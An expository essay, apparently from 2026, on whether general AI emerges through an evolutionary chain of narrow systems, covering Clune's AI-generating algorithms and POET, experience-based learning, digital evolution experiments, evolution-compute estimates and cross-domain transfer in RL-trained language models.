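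GPT-6 Astra is general in the sense that matters here, so several of the sceptics' predictions have failed. Mugan expected networks trained on large amounts of text to get only a "flavor" of what people meant, because people leave so much unsaid. For example, someone who is asked where the tamales are says "the fridge" without explaining which one. Models now handle such omissions well enough to carry out long instructions. Voss doubted that teams without a theory of general intelligence would find the right design by accident, but general AI came about in much that way, from a network designed for translation.

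Mitchell's record is mixed. In 2021 she listed conversational companions and housekeeping robots among the technologies that had proved harder to build than people expected. Conversational companions now exist, but capable housekeeping robots are still rare. This difference fits Moravec's paradox fairly well and leaves some room for her view that human intelligence depends on having a body.

Chollet was partly right and later changed his mind. He had said that language models could only retrieve and blend what they had memorised, and that making them bigger wouldn't help. On ARC-AGI, his test of unfamiliar puzzles, models that relied on pretraining alone reached only about 10%, even after growing roughly 50,000-fold. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which worked through possible solutions during the test, scored 76%. Chollet called this the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI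 model, though he objected to the cost. The earlier models had lacked an ingredient, but OpenAI added it to a pretrained language model, which is close to the kind of addition Voss had ruled out.

It is still unclear what kind of intelligence these models have. Mitchell has more recently suggested that they may contain huge "bags of heuristics", or problem-solving shortcuts, according to *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*. She means this as a criticism, but if enough shortcuts can add up to a system like Astra, then narrow pieces do accumulate into general ability inside one network, without engineers to join them.

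The forum post *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two possibilities. General intelligence might be one compact method that works almost everywhere, or an ensemble of narrow methods plus something that selects them or makes new ones. The human brain provides evidence for both. People with damage to one small region can lose the ability to tell faces apart and still recognise objects, which suggests separate narrow methods. But in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision can take on reading braille, which suggests a more general learning method.

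Two of the sceptics' claims have held up better. Nobody has produced a general system by combining narrow ones, and the chess program Stockfish is no more general than Deep Blue was. Models also still learn far less efficiently than people. They need many times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. As Sutton complains, their weights also do not change while they work, so an assistant can keep notes about a user but does not become more skilled with practice as a new employee would.

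Sutton expects future machines to keep learning on the job. Because they will be digital, people could copy an experienced machine and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each new one on internet data again. Each generation would then inherit the skills of the last, as in the evolutionary chain, but every machine would be a general learner instead of a narrow application.

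## The view that an automated search can produce general AI

Sutton wants people to build only the methods that can discover a mind's contents. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed automating the discovery of those methods too. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) called for an AI-generating algorithm, a process that starts simple and learns by itself how to produce general AI. People would set up the process and pay for the computing but would not design the steps in between.

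### The case against building it by hand

Clune thought nearly all AI researchers were following what he called the manual path, in which people first find the building blocks of intelligence and then combine them into one working machine. He listed more than 50 candidate blocks, including attention, curiosity, planning, writeable memory and ways to stop a network from forgetting old skills. Nobody knew which version of each block was right or how many blocks were still missing.

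Combining the blocks might be even harder. A block can work well with some blocks and badly with others, and an engineer with dozens of interacting networks would struggle to tell which one was causing a problem. The efforts Clune knew of had combined perhaps six to thirteen blocks. He thought the full job might need a huge team working for years, as in the Apollo programme, while AI researchers mostly work in small groups that publish a few papers a year. Combining the parts of a single mind is harder than combining Drexler's services, which developers can test separately.

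Clune's next premise, which is close to Sutton's lesson, is that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones, as they did in computer vision, and usually suit more tasks. Clune saw the same shift starting in the tools of machine learning. By 2019, an automated search had found the network design with the best score on ImageNet, a popular image recognition test for which people had spent years designing networks by hand.

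His last premise is that such a process has worked once already. Darwinian evolution is simple and has no intelligence of its own, yet it led from the first replicators to the human mind. This shows that an automatic process can produce general intelligence, but not that one can do so with an amount of computation anyone could obtain. Clune called the amount nature used "unfathomable".

He concluded that an automated search was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but was very unsure. He said he would be much more confident if vastly more computing power were available. He expected the manual path to give better and more useful systems for some time.

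If GPT-6 Astra counts as general AI, the forecast was wrong, because people designed the transformer and its training methods and wrote the text it was trained on. But nobody had to assemble dozens of separate blocks. Clune had allowed for this, writing that a few blocks might be enough, which would make the manual path look more like his own. Language models ended up somewhere between the two paths, since people designed the learner but not its abilities.

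### What the search would have to learn

Clune divides the work into three "pillars": the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments it learns in. Architecture search, one of the kinds of automation Drexler listed, is the most familiar. It takes a lot of computation because testing a design usually means training it.

Researchers use meta-learning, or learning to learn, to find better learning algorithms. An outer process trains a learner on many tasks and rewards it for picking up each new task quickly. One version looks for starting weights that can be adapted to any of the tasks with only a few steps of ordinary training. Another trains a network with a kind of short-term memory until it can learn through its internal activity, without changing its weights. Clune and his colleagues used meta-learning to reduce forgetting in a network that learned 600 tasks one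 after another.

Clune can also use meta-learning to answer the complaint that AI learns inefficiently. The outer process can be as wasteful as evolution was if it produces a learner that needs few examples. Chollet's measure of intelligence would still take into account whatever the outer process had built into that learner, but anyone who wanted to use the learner would mainly care how quickly it learned something new.

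Clune considered the environments the hardest and least studied part. Self-play makes the opponent harder to beat but doesn't change the game, so no amount of practice at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. An AI-generating algorithm would have to invent new environments, including their scoring rules, and present them in an order the learner could handle.

It could aim these lessons at a task people had chosen in advance. Clune thought this would work only when the learner was already fairly close to the goal. For general AI he preferred an open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges and new solutions with no final target. General intelligence would eventually appear as the solution to one of the challenges, and people would recognize it.

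### How POET works

Clune had a small working example. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2019), which Clune co-wrote, describes a program that invents obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged robots to cross them. A few numbers describe each course: the height of its tree stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that takes in 24 sensor readings and sends four commands to the robot's joints.

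POET starts with flat ground and an agent with random weights. It then repeats these steps:

1. It trains every agent for a while on the agent's own course.
2. When an agent scores at least 200, its course can have "children", which are copies with some of the numbers changed at random. Each child course gets a copy of the parent's agent.
3. POET throws out any child on which that agent scores below 50 or above 300, since the course is then too hard or too easy to teach it much. It favours the children that differ most from earlier courses. When there are too many courses, it removes the oldest.
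4. It regularly tries out agents on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The training in the first step is itself a simple imitation of evolution. POET makes *n* copies of an agent's weights, θ, and adds different random noise, ε, to each. It scores every copy and moves the weights towards the noise that led to high scores:

θ ← θ + *α* · (1/*nσ*) · Σ *E*(θ + *σ*ε) ε

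Here *E* is the score on the course, *σ* sets the amount of noise, and *α* sets the size of the move. POET used 512 copies for each step.

Wang and colleagues then trained new agents directly on three of the hard courses POET had solved, with wide gaps, rugged ground and high stumps. They used the same training method and made five attempts per course. To pass, an agent must reach the far end and score at least 230 points. The best scores from direct training were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. An agent loses 100 points if it falls, so these agents had learned to stop at the first dangerous obstacle.

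Starting on the hardest course is a poor way to learn, so the researchers also tried starting on flat ground and raising the difficulty step by step towards the target, using as much computing as POET had used to reach it. This often worked for the easiest of three grades of difficulty but failed on the two harder ones.

The exchange of agents seems to explain much of the difference. In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle along without fully standing up, which was good enough there. POET copied this agent to a child course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. POET later moved the upright agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the original and eventually scored 349. The shuffling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and it did not learn to stand even after 3,000 further rounds on flat ground. In each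 full run, POET tested agents from other courses about 19,000 times, and roughly half of the tests led to a replacement. Without these exchanges, POET solved none of the hardest grade of courses.

This is a small version of the evolutionary chain. Each agent is narrow, and later ones inherit skills from earlier ones by a route nobody planned. Unlike the programs from AlphaGo to MuZero, these agents pass on their trained weights, which is easy because they all have the same body and sensors. But the chain produced specialists, each adapted to its own course, rather than one robot that could walk anywhere. Clune suggested adding a reward for agents that can handle many niches.

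The comparison also favours POET because the researchers picked the targets from courses it had already solved. The results therefore don't show that POET could solve a course somebody else had chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. General AI is such a target, so the search would reach it only if one of its many paths happened to lead there.

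### Why ambitious goals mislead

Two of POET's designers, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, had already argued that an ambitious goal is a bad guide to the steps that lead to it. Clune borrows their example of trying to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would score zero, so the scores would be no help in choosing which ones to keep.

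Selecting for higher scores can also keep a search from reaching its goal. The robot that stands still at the edge of a gap can't improve gradually, because any small change makes it fall and lose points. Similarly, according to Clune, rewarding engineers for heating food faster would have produced better stoves, and anyone who wanted a microwave oven should have invested in radar instead.

Lehman and Stanley responded with novelty search, an algorithm that ignores the goal and keeps whatever behaves differently from everything before it. Clune imagines a robot in a simulated San Francisco that is rewarded only for reaching places no earlier robot has reached. It would need to learn to climb stairs, cross streets, open doors and perhaps pick locks. Novelty search has solved mazes in which programs that aim straight for the exit get stuck in dead ends.

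The historical examples are less convincing than the mazes because people choose them in hindsight. They remember that radar led to the microwave oven and forget the many inventions that led to nothing notable. Pursuing a goal directly also works well when something supplies the intermediate steps, as self-play did for AlphaZero.

Language models are mixed evidence for Stanley and Lehman's view. The transformer was a stepping stone that almost nobody recognised, as they would expect. But developers then spent years improving a single fixed score, the accuracy of a model's predictions about text, and got a very wide range of abilities. That score doesn't measure general intelligence, though. It may be enough to find a reachable goal that happens to require many different skills.

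### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, presented a newer version of the view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They argued that human data is limited in content as well as quantity, because it doesn't include theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. An agent that learns from its own actions can keep producing new data, and the data gets harder as the agent improves.

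Their main example is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. People therefore supplied about a thousandth of the total.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to judge their actions by the results. Today an expert might read a model's cake recipe and say whether it looks good. This limits the model to ideas the expert can already appreciate. Silver and Sutton argue that it would be better for somebody to bake the cake and say how it tasted. Other scores could come from exam results, sales, energy use or carbon dioxide measurements.

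They also suggest how one agent could serve many goals. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a separate neural network would turn that request into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user was unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the score. The agent could then learn a great deal with only a little human feedback to direct it.

Silver and Sutton differ from Clune on where the learning should take place. Clune planned to use simulated worlds, and expected that a general AI trained in one would learn quickly enough to adapt to the real world by itself. Silver and Sutton point out that reinforcement learning had already mastered Go, poker and StarCraft in simulation but had not carried over to open-ended problems, which rarely have one clear score. They think the real world can supply the variety that the simulators lacked.

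### Two companies betting on the idea

Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, the largest first investment round ever in Europe. Three of the six people it later hired as co-founders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player.

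*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the investor Sequoia, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge for itself, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation. This is the purest version of the view, and it goes further than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. Sequoia says the system will learn "in a world built to teach it", which somebody will have to build, either directly or by building a program that can. This world sounds closer to Clune's simulated worlds than to the everyday experience Silver wrote about with Sutton.

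Clune co-founded the other company, Recursive Superintelligence. It had fewer than 30 staff when it announced a $650 million investment in May 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). It plans to build AI that improves AI through open-ended algorithms, then apply the same approach to other sciences. Dina (2026) reports in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that two months after that announcement the company committed $410 million to a single computing contract with Amazon, and that it expects its later contracts to be larger. This spending fits Clune's view in 2019 that computing power would determine whether his path could win.

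Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system set records for training a language model on a fixed budget, for training a small model quickly, and for speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

These are useful advances in automating research, but each had a target and a score that people could state beforehand. In Clune's terms, they aim at a chosen task, an approach he thought unlikely to lead to general AI. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, made a similar distinction in a talk also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), between systems that really improve themselves and short runs that optimise one small program.

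Clune has also changed where the search begins. In 2019 he wanted an algorithm that would bootstrap itself "from scratch". His more recent essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* treats AI-generating algorithms and self-improving AI as the same thing, and the research it cites relies on models already trained on human data. One of his 2025 papers uses such models to come up with new strategies in self-play. In another, a model explores its own abilities to find surprising strengths and failures. Clune also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software but not the pretrained model inside it. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, one of the company's main investors, presents the company's work as a complement to pretraining.

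Ineffable hopes to do without human examples, while Recursive hopes to automate the research and can accept a starting point that contains a vast amount of human writing.

### The world and the scoring rule

Critics can object that people still make the choices that matter most. In POET, they wrote the rule that decides how many points an agent earns at each moment:

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor force)

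They also set the penalty for falling, the kinds of obstacle and their maximum sizes, and the limits of 50 and 300 that decide which courses survive. POET can widen a gap, but it can't invent a door or a chessboard, because none of the numbers that describe a course represents one. *Enhanced POET* (2020) concedes that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

Clune accepted much of this. He wrote that an AI-generating algorithm is "not free of building blocks", and that POET would always be confined to its own type of world. He proposed letting a neural network generate the environments, since in principle it could produce anything from pictures to entire virtual worlds. In an early test, one network made training images that taught another to recognise handwritten digits. People could not recognise the images, yet the second network learned from them four times faster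 than from real digits. But people had chosen digit recognition as the goal. Clune also warned that if the generator could make any world, there might be too many to search, so people might need to limit it to worlds with realistic physics.

It is still unclear which new environments should be kept, and Clune said he had no answer. His best suggestion was to reward an environment if agents trained in earlier environments learn it faster than untrained agents do, but still have something to learn. This would rule out puzzles that share nothing with earlier environments, but it would not ensure that the skills were useful, since a long series of increasingly strange card games could meet both conditions.

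The objection shows that an automated search needs some human input, but not that it needs a massive amount. POET's designers made their choices once, and after that they designed no courses and planned no order of lessons, however many skills the agents learned. This took less work than engineering each step would have. But the same choices limited how far the search could go. Once it has exhausted its world, people have to build a richer one, and nobody knows how rich a world must be before general intelligence can emerge in it.

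Silver and Sutton would have agents learn in the real world instead of a constructed one. The real world certainly has enough variety, but learning from it is slow. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times in an afternoon, while a health assistant may have to wait months for evidence of whether its advice helped.

Pretrained models offer a quicker solution. A model trained on text about doors, chess and swimming can write new environments that include them, and can make a reasonable prediction about which ones people would find worthwhile. Clune anticipated this in 2019, when he suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet so that it could draw on textbooks and videos. Using pretrained models could spare people much of the work of designing environments and scores, but the search would still depend on what people have already written.

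## Does biological evolution support the picture of a chain?

The picture of AI progress as an evolutionary chain is based on an account of how animals evolved. Each ancestor of humans survived because it suited its own surroundings, not because of what it would lead to, and passed on most of its design with small changes. General intelligence appeared only at the end, after hundreds of millions of years of nervous systems with narrower functions. If AI works the same way, a chess program only has to be good enough at chess to survive, and something general may eventually descend from it.

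The chain picture traces a single line of descent back from its most general member, but most lines never produced anything so general. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a philosophy paper, gives figures of at least 4 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar organisms, about 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. Insects have thrived for over 400 million years without anything like human intelligence. The chess program Stockfish is in much the same position, because its niche rewards only chess and no other skill. Survival in a niche is therefore not enough to produce general ability, and the analogy needs some account of when narrow skills build up into general ones.

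### Evolution in a computer

Fossils leave out most of the intermediate steps. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studies evolution inside a computer, where every step can be recorded. Its "digital organisms" are short programs that copy themselves. Each one's genome is a loop of instructions taken from a set of 26. Copying is imperfect, so an offspring sometimes has an instruction changed, added or missing. The simulated world has room for only 3,600 organisms, and each newborn replaces an existing one, so programs that copy themselves faster become more common.

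An organism copies itself faster if it gets more energy, which here means permission to execute more instructions. It earns extra energy by reading strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputting the correct result of applying a logic function to them. The researchers rewarded nine functions. The hardest, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical operation in the instruction set is NAND, which gives a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Organisms have to build every other function out of it, and EQU takes at least five NANDs.

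Each function multiplied an organism's energy by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of NANDs the function needs. The multiplier was 2 for the simplest functions and 32 for EQU. An organism that performed all nine would get about 33 million times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, even though they produced more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

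The simpler functions helped because evolution reused their parts. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. But no particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers left one or two of them unrewarded, in every possible combination, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

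Progress wasn't steady either. In the closely studied population, 18 of the 111 steps to EQU were harmful. The step just before EQU disabled NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, yet the next mutation in their line produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

This is strong evidence that stepping stones can matter enormously even when nobody knows in advance which ones will. But the researchers wrote the ancestor by hand, with a working copying routine, and supplied rewards that rose with difficulty. They expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts that evolution can build complex things, but it doesn't show that the tasks people want from AI build on one another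 in the same way. All nine functions were made from the same operation, so a part that evolved for one had a good chance of being useful in another, whereas tasks like chess and translation have much less in common.

The organisms became broader as well as more capable. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. But in the closely studied population, the lineage had regained its lost functions by step 306 and could perform all nine. Selection favored breadth because one organism could collect every reward, whereas being able to translate French does not help a chess engine sell.

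### Brooks, Kirsh and the earwig

In a 1991 paper, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the timing of evolution to advise engineers. He pointed out that single-celled life arose about 3.5 billion years ago, and that fish and insects took roughly another three billion years to appear. Humans in something like their present form arrived 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Nearly all of that time went into developing creatures that could sense their surroundings and move around in them well enough to survive. Brooks concluded that these abilities were the hard part, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple to add once they exist.

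Brooks wanted to start with complete robots about as capable as insects, run them in real rooms, and add abilities in layers. The lowest layer might stop the robot from bumping into things, the next might make it wander, and a later one might send it to look for something. Each layer had to work before he added the next. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a history of Brooks's paper and its influence, quotes his rough model of evolution, in which "things get built up and accreted over time". His plan applied the evolutionary chain to engineering, but it needed engineers throughout, since he relied on "careful design of the simple behaviors and their interactions" to produce anything useful.

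In his reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) agreed that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no concepts. A robot can stop when something looms in front of it without knowing what the thing is. People can do a jigsaw puzzle in a similar way, because the shape of the gap shows which piece fits and a correct piece never causes trouble later. But Kirsh doubted that this describes 97% of human activity, a figure he took from Brooks's challenge to the rest of AI. People have to think about how many cups to bring when making tea for guests, or judge how much paper they need to wrap a parcel.

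For Kirsh, having a concept includes the ability to notice what stays the same across different situations and combine it with other knowledge. He imagined a robot that picks up Coke cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny curved surface. It would probably fail with a coffee cup, which has neither. Engineers could add a layer for cups, then another for the next object, until the system became so complicated that they had to redesign it. The robot would gain skills, but people would still be the ones noticing that a can and a cup call for much the same action.

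Kirsh also suggested that culture could explain the timing, because it passes on information much faster than genes do. Once people had language, they could store precise information and teach it to others, so human abilities may have grown quickly at the end even if reasoning isn't simple.

AI's later history fits Kirsh's explanation better. Language models learned to write and reason by training on text that human culture had accumulated. Brooks was right that sensing and moving are hard, but AI did not have to master them first. He later co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba, an insect-like robot that vacuums floors very well but offered no obvious route to reasoning.

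### The trouble with a sample of one planet

Clune treated human evolution as proof that an automatic process can produce general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom accept that it can, but ask how much luck was involved. Intelligence might arise on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone able to ask the question will come from a planet where it did arise, so they would find the same success in their past however unlikely it was.

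How much this weakens the evidence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. The question is how likely she should now think it is that the coin landed heads.

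According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. She was certain to get a low number if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of one if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence for tails, since tails creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel out, and she should think heads and tails equally likely.

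The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. It favours this view so strongly that hardly any biological evidence could change the answer, and Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to settling a factual question this way. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is almost no evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve. Estimating those odds requires evidence that observers would not have been bound to find.

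Intelligent animals outside the human line provide some evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. An untrained crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved whether or not crows could do this, so Betty's hook suggests that tool use is not a fluke.

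All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, though, and evolving neurons may have been the unlikely step. No other living species has reached human-level ability, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first. Shulman and Bostrom are also not sure that the intelligence of octopuses or crows could develop into the human kind. They compare it to chess programs, which outplay people using methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. Evolution therefore supports the early part of the chain better than the last part, where general ability is supposed to appear.

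### How much computation did evolution use?

Even if evolution didn't need luck, it had a great many animals and a very long time. Forecasters have tried to express this as a number of arithmetic operations, to judge whether a computer could repeat the process. The best-known estimate is by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain that it multiplies the number of seconds since the first neurons, the average number of animals alive, and the operations per second in an average brain, which Cotra took to be about as powerful as a nematode worm's:

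10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that Cotra's figure counts the brains but not the world they lived in, which a simulation would also need. How much computation the world would add depends on how detailed it must be. The blogger meanderingmoose considered simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. The forecaster Ege Erdil instead asked how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could have powered at most. Erdil also suggested raising Cotra's figure to as much as 10⁴⁷ in case Earth had been unusually lucky.

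Shulman and Bostrom had earlier estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how detailed a simulated neuron has to be.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Neurons, simulated over a billion years | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
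| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, used as efficiently as a human body uses energy | At most 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | Activity in all animal brains | 10⁴¹ |
| Erdil | Sunlight, used as efficiently as physics allows | 10⁴⁵ |
| meanderingmoose | Every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ |

Training current models takes far less computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this count includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post suggests that the largest models may have used more. On Cotra's figures, all the animals alive at any one time together performed about 10²⁵ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations equals about ten seconds of evolution. Even the lowest figure in the table is more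 than a trillion times as large as that training run.

Some of the difference is waste, because much of evolution's selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Where animals tend to die young, a brain that is good at learning may not help them enough to make up for the energy it uses. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid many of these inefficiencies, but they could not tell whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

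The estimates for evolution also include every failure, while the figure for Claude covers one training run and not the experiments that led to it. But even if we added a million more runs of the same size, the lowest estimate for evolution would still be over a million times larger than the total.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that language models have a head start on evolution. They train on the writing of people whose brains had already evolved and who had been recording what they learned for thousands of years. The compute counted for a training run doesn't include the computation that went into producing those people.

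A human life may be a fairer comparison. The research group Epoch AI describes a "lifetime anchor", based on the computation a brain performs as it matures. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, Cotra's figure for one person, thirty years comes to about 10²⁴ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about a hundred times that. This comparison is not quite fair either, since a model starts with random weights instead of an evolved brain and reads more than any person could.

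The relatively small amount of compute used by today's models therefore doesn't show that a search could reach general intelligence with little compute and no human data, as Ineffable Intelligence hopes. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it only had to master board games with a few rules. A search through richer worlds might be feasible, but it would have to be enormously more efficient than evolution was. Starting from human culture avoids much of that computation because it relies on massive human input at the beginning.

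### Breeding and borrowing

AI systems survive because customers buy them or engineers choose to keep working on them. This is more like breeding dogs or pigeons than like natural selection, where nobody decides which animals will have young. Turing's plan for a child machine already used the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

A chain of AI systems can pass through stages that are no use to anyone yet, so it can take some routes that natural selection rarely would. In the digital-organism experiment, the line that lost NAND had only two members and would probably have died out if EQU had not appeared almost at once. Engineers can wait much longer for an improvement, just as a breeder can keep an animal that would not survive in the wild. Some engineers, for example, kept developing neural networks through years when most researchers doubted them.

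But breeders tend to get only what they select for. The Stockfish team keeps the changes that make the program better at chess, and after many generations it is a stronger chess program. People could select for general ability instead, as companies now do when they develop assistants for many kinds of work. This is an advantage over natural selection, which did not favor intelligence for its own sake, but it depends on people wanting general ability and finding a way to measure it.

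Inheritance also works differently. Animals get their genes from their parents, so an octopus can't inherit a useful part of a crow's brain. Each digital organism had only one parent, and Lenski and colleagues noted that sex might speed up the evolution of complex features by combining functions from separate lineages. But sex usually combines genes only within a species. Bacteria can pick up genes from distant relatives, but animals rarely do.

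Engineers can borrow from any system whose workings they understand. AlphaGo and Queen, the Princeton chess model, both combined separate lines of work. Branches in the family tree of such systems keep rejoining, so the systems develop more like culture than like animal species.

Borrowing also weakens the reason for expecting general ability to come last. An animal lineage has to evolve nearly all its parts itself and survive at every stage, while engineers can collect parts in whatever order different fields produce them. The half-billion years between the first fish and the first humans are therefore a poor guide to how many narrow systems have to come before a general one.

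## Do skills learned in narrow domains transfer and combine?

The digital organisms that Lenski and colleagues studied could evolve the hardest logic function because it shared parts with the easier ones. Similarly, in a chain of AI systems, skills from one task would have to transfer to the next or combine with others in new ways. Otherwise, somebody would have to pay to develop each new ability from scratch.

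### Transfer between tasks

In May 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a transformer trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights. Gato treated words, pixels, joint movements and button presses as one sequence and predicted what came next. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

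Many of the experts Gato imitated were narrow AI systems that DeepMind had recorded playing the games and controlling the simulated robots. This resembles the evolutionary chain, with specialists passing their skills to a generalist. But one network can evidently store hundreds of skills without getting much better at learning new ones. When DeepMind gave Gato a few demonstrations of unfamiliar tasks, its earlier training helped with some of them but not with Atari boxing, which looks quite different from the other games.

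Language models are a better test, because pretraining gives them a common language for all their tasks. Developers do much of the models' reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where verifiers can check the answers. If this training improved everything else the models do, two narrow subjects could provide much of the training needed for a general system.

Training in a narrow domain can improve some skills outside it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training included almost no programming. Its score on graduate-level science questions stayed at 43.4%.

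Conversation improved too. On a test that compares a model's replies with those of another model, the win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Yin and colleagues then trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, using a second network that predicts which replies people would prefer. That copy had a higher win rate, 61.2%, and scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, close to the 79.8% scored by the copy trained on mathematics.

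That last result seems more likely to come from stronger general habits, such as working through a problem before answering, than from knowledge of one subject helping with another, since chat requests don't teach much mathematics. The model had probably partly picked up these habits in pretraining, and both kinds of training then strengthened them.

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and the other by imitating correct solutions written by a stronger model.

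| Test (scores in %) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies of the model learned the mathematics, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, but the one that imitated got worse at several other things. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning mostly affected words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So". This makes sense, because in reinforcement learning a model practises on its own attempts instead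 of copying another model's style.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) reports more discouraging results from 18 published models trained with reinforcement learning. On average the models gained 2.87% in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19% in the others. One programming model gained 30.12% at programming and lost 23.31% elsewhere.

To separate the subjects, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. The researchers think this is because mathematics and programming both follow fixed logical steps, while a legal question may involve weighing conflicting evidence from a long document.

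The studies may disagree partly because they started with different kinds of models. Yin and Huan began with raw pretrained models, which almost any further training could improve a lot. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could already follow instructions, so further training could improve them less and damage them more.

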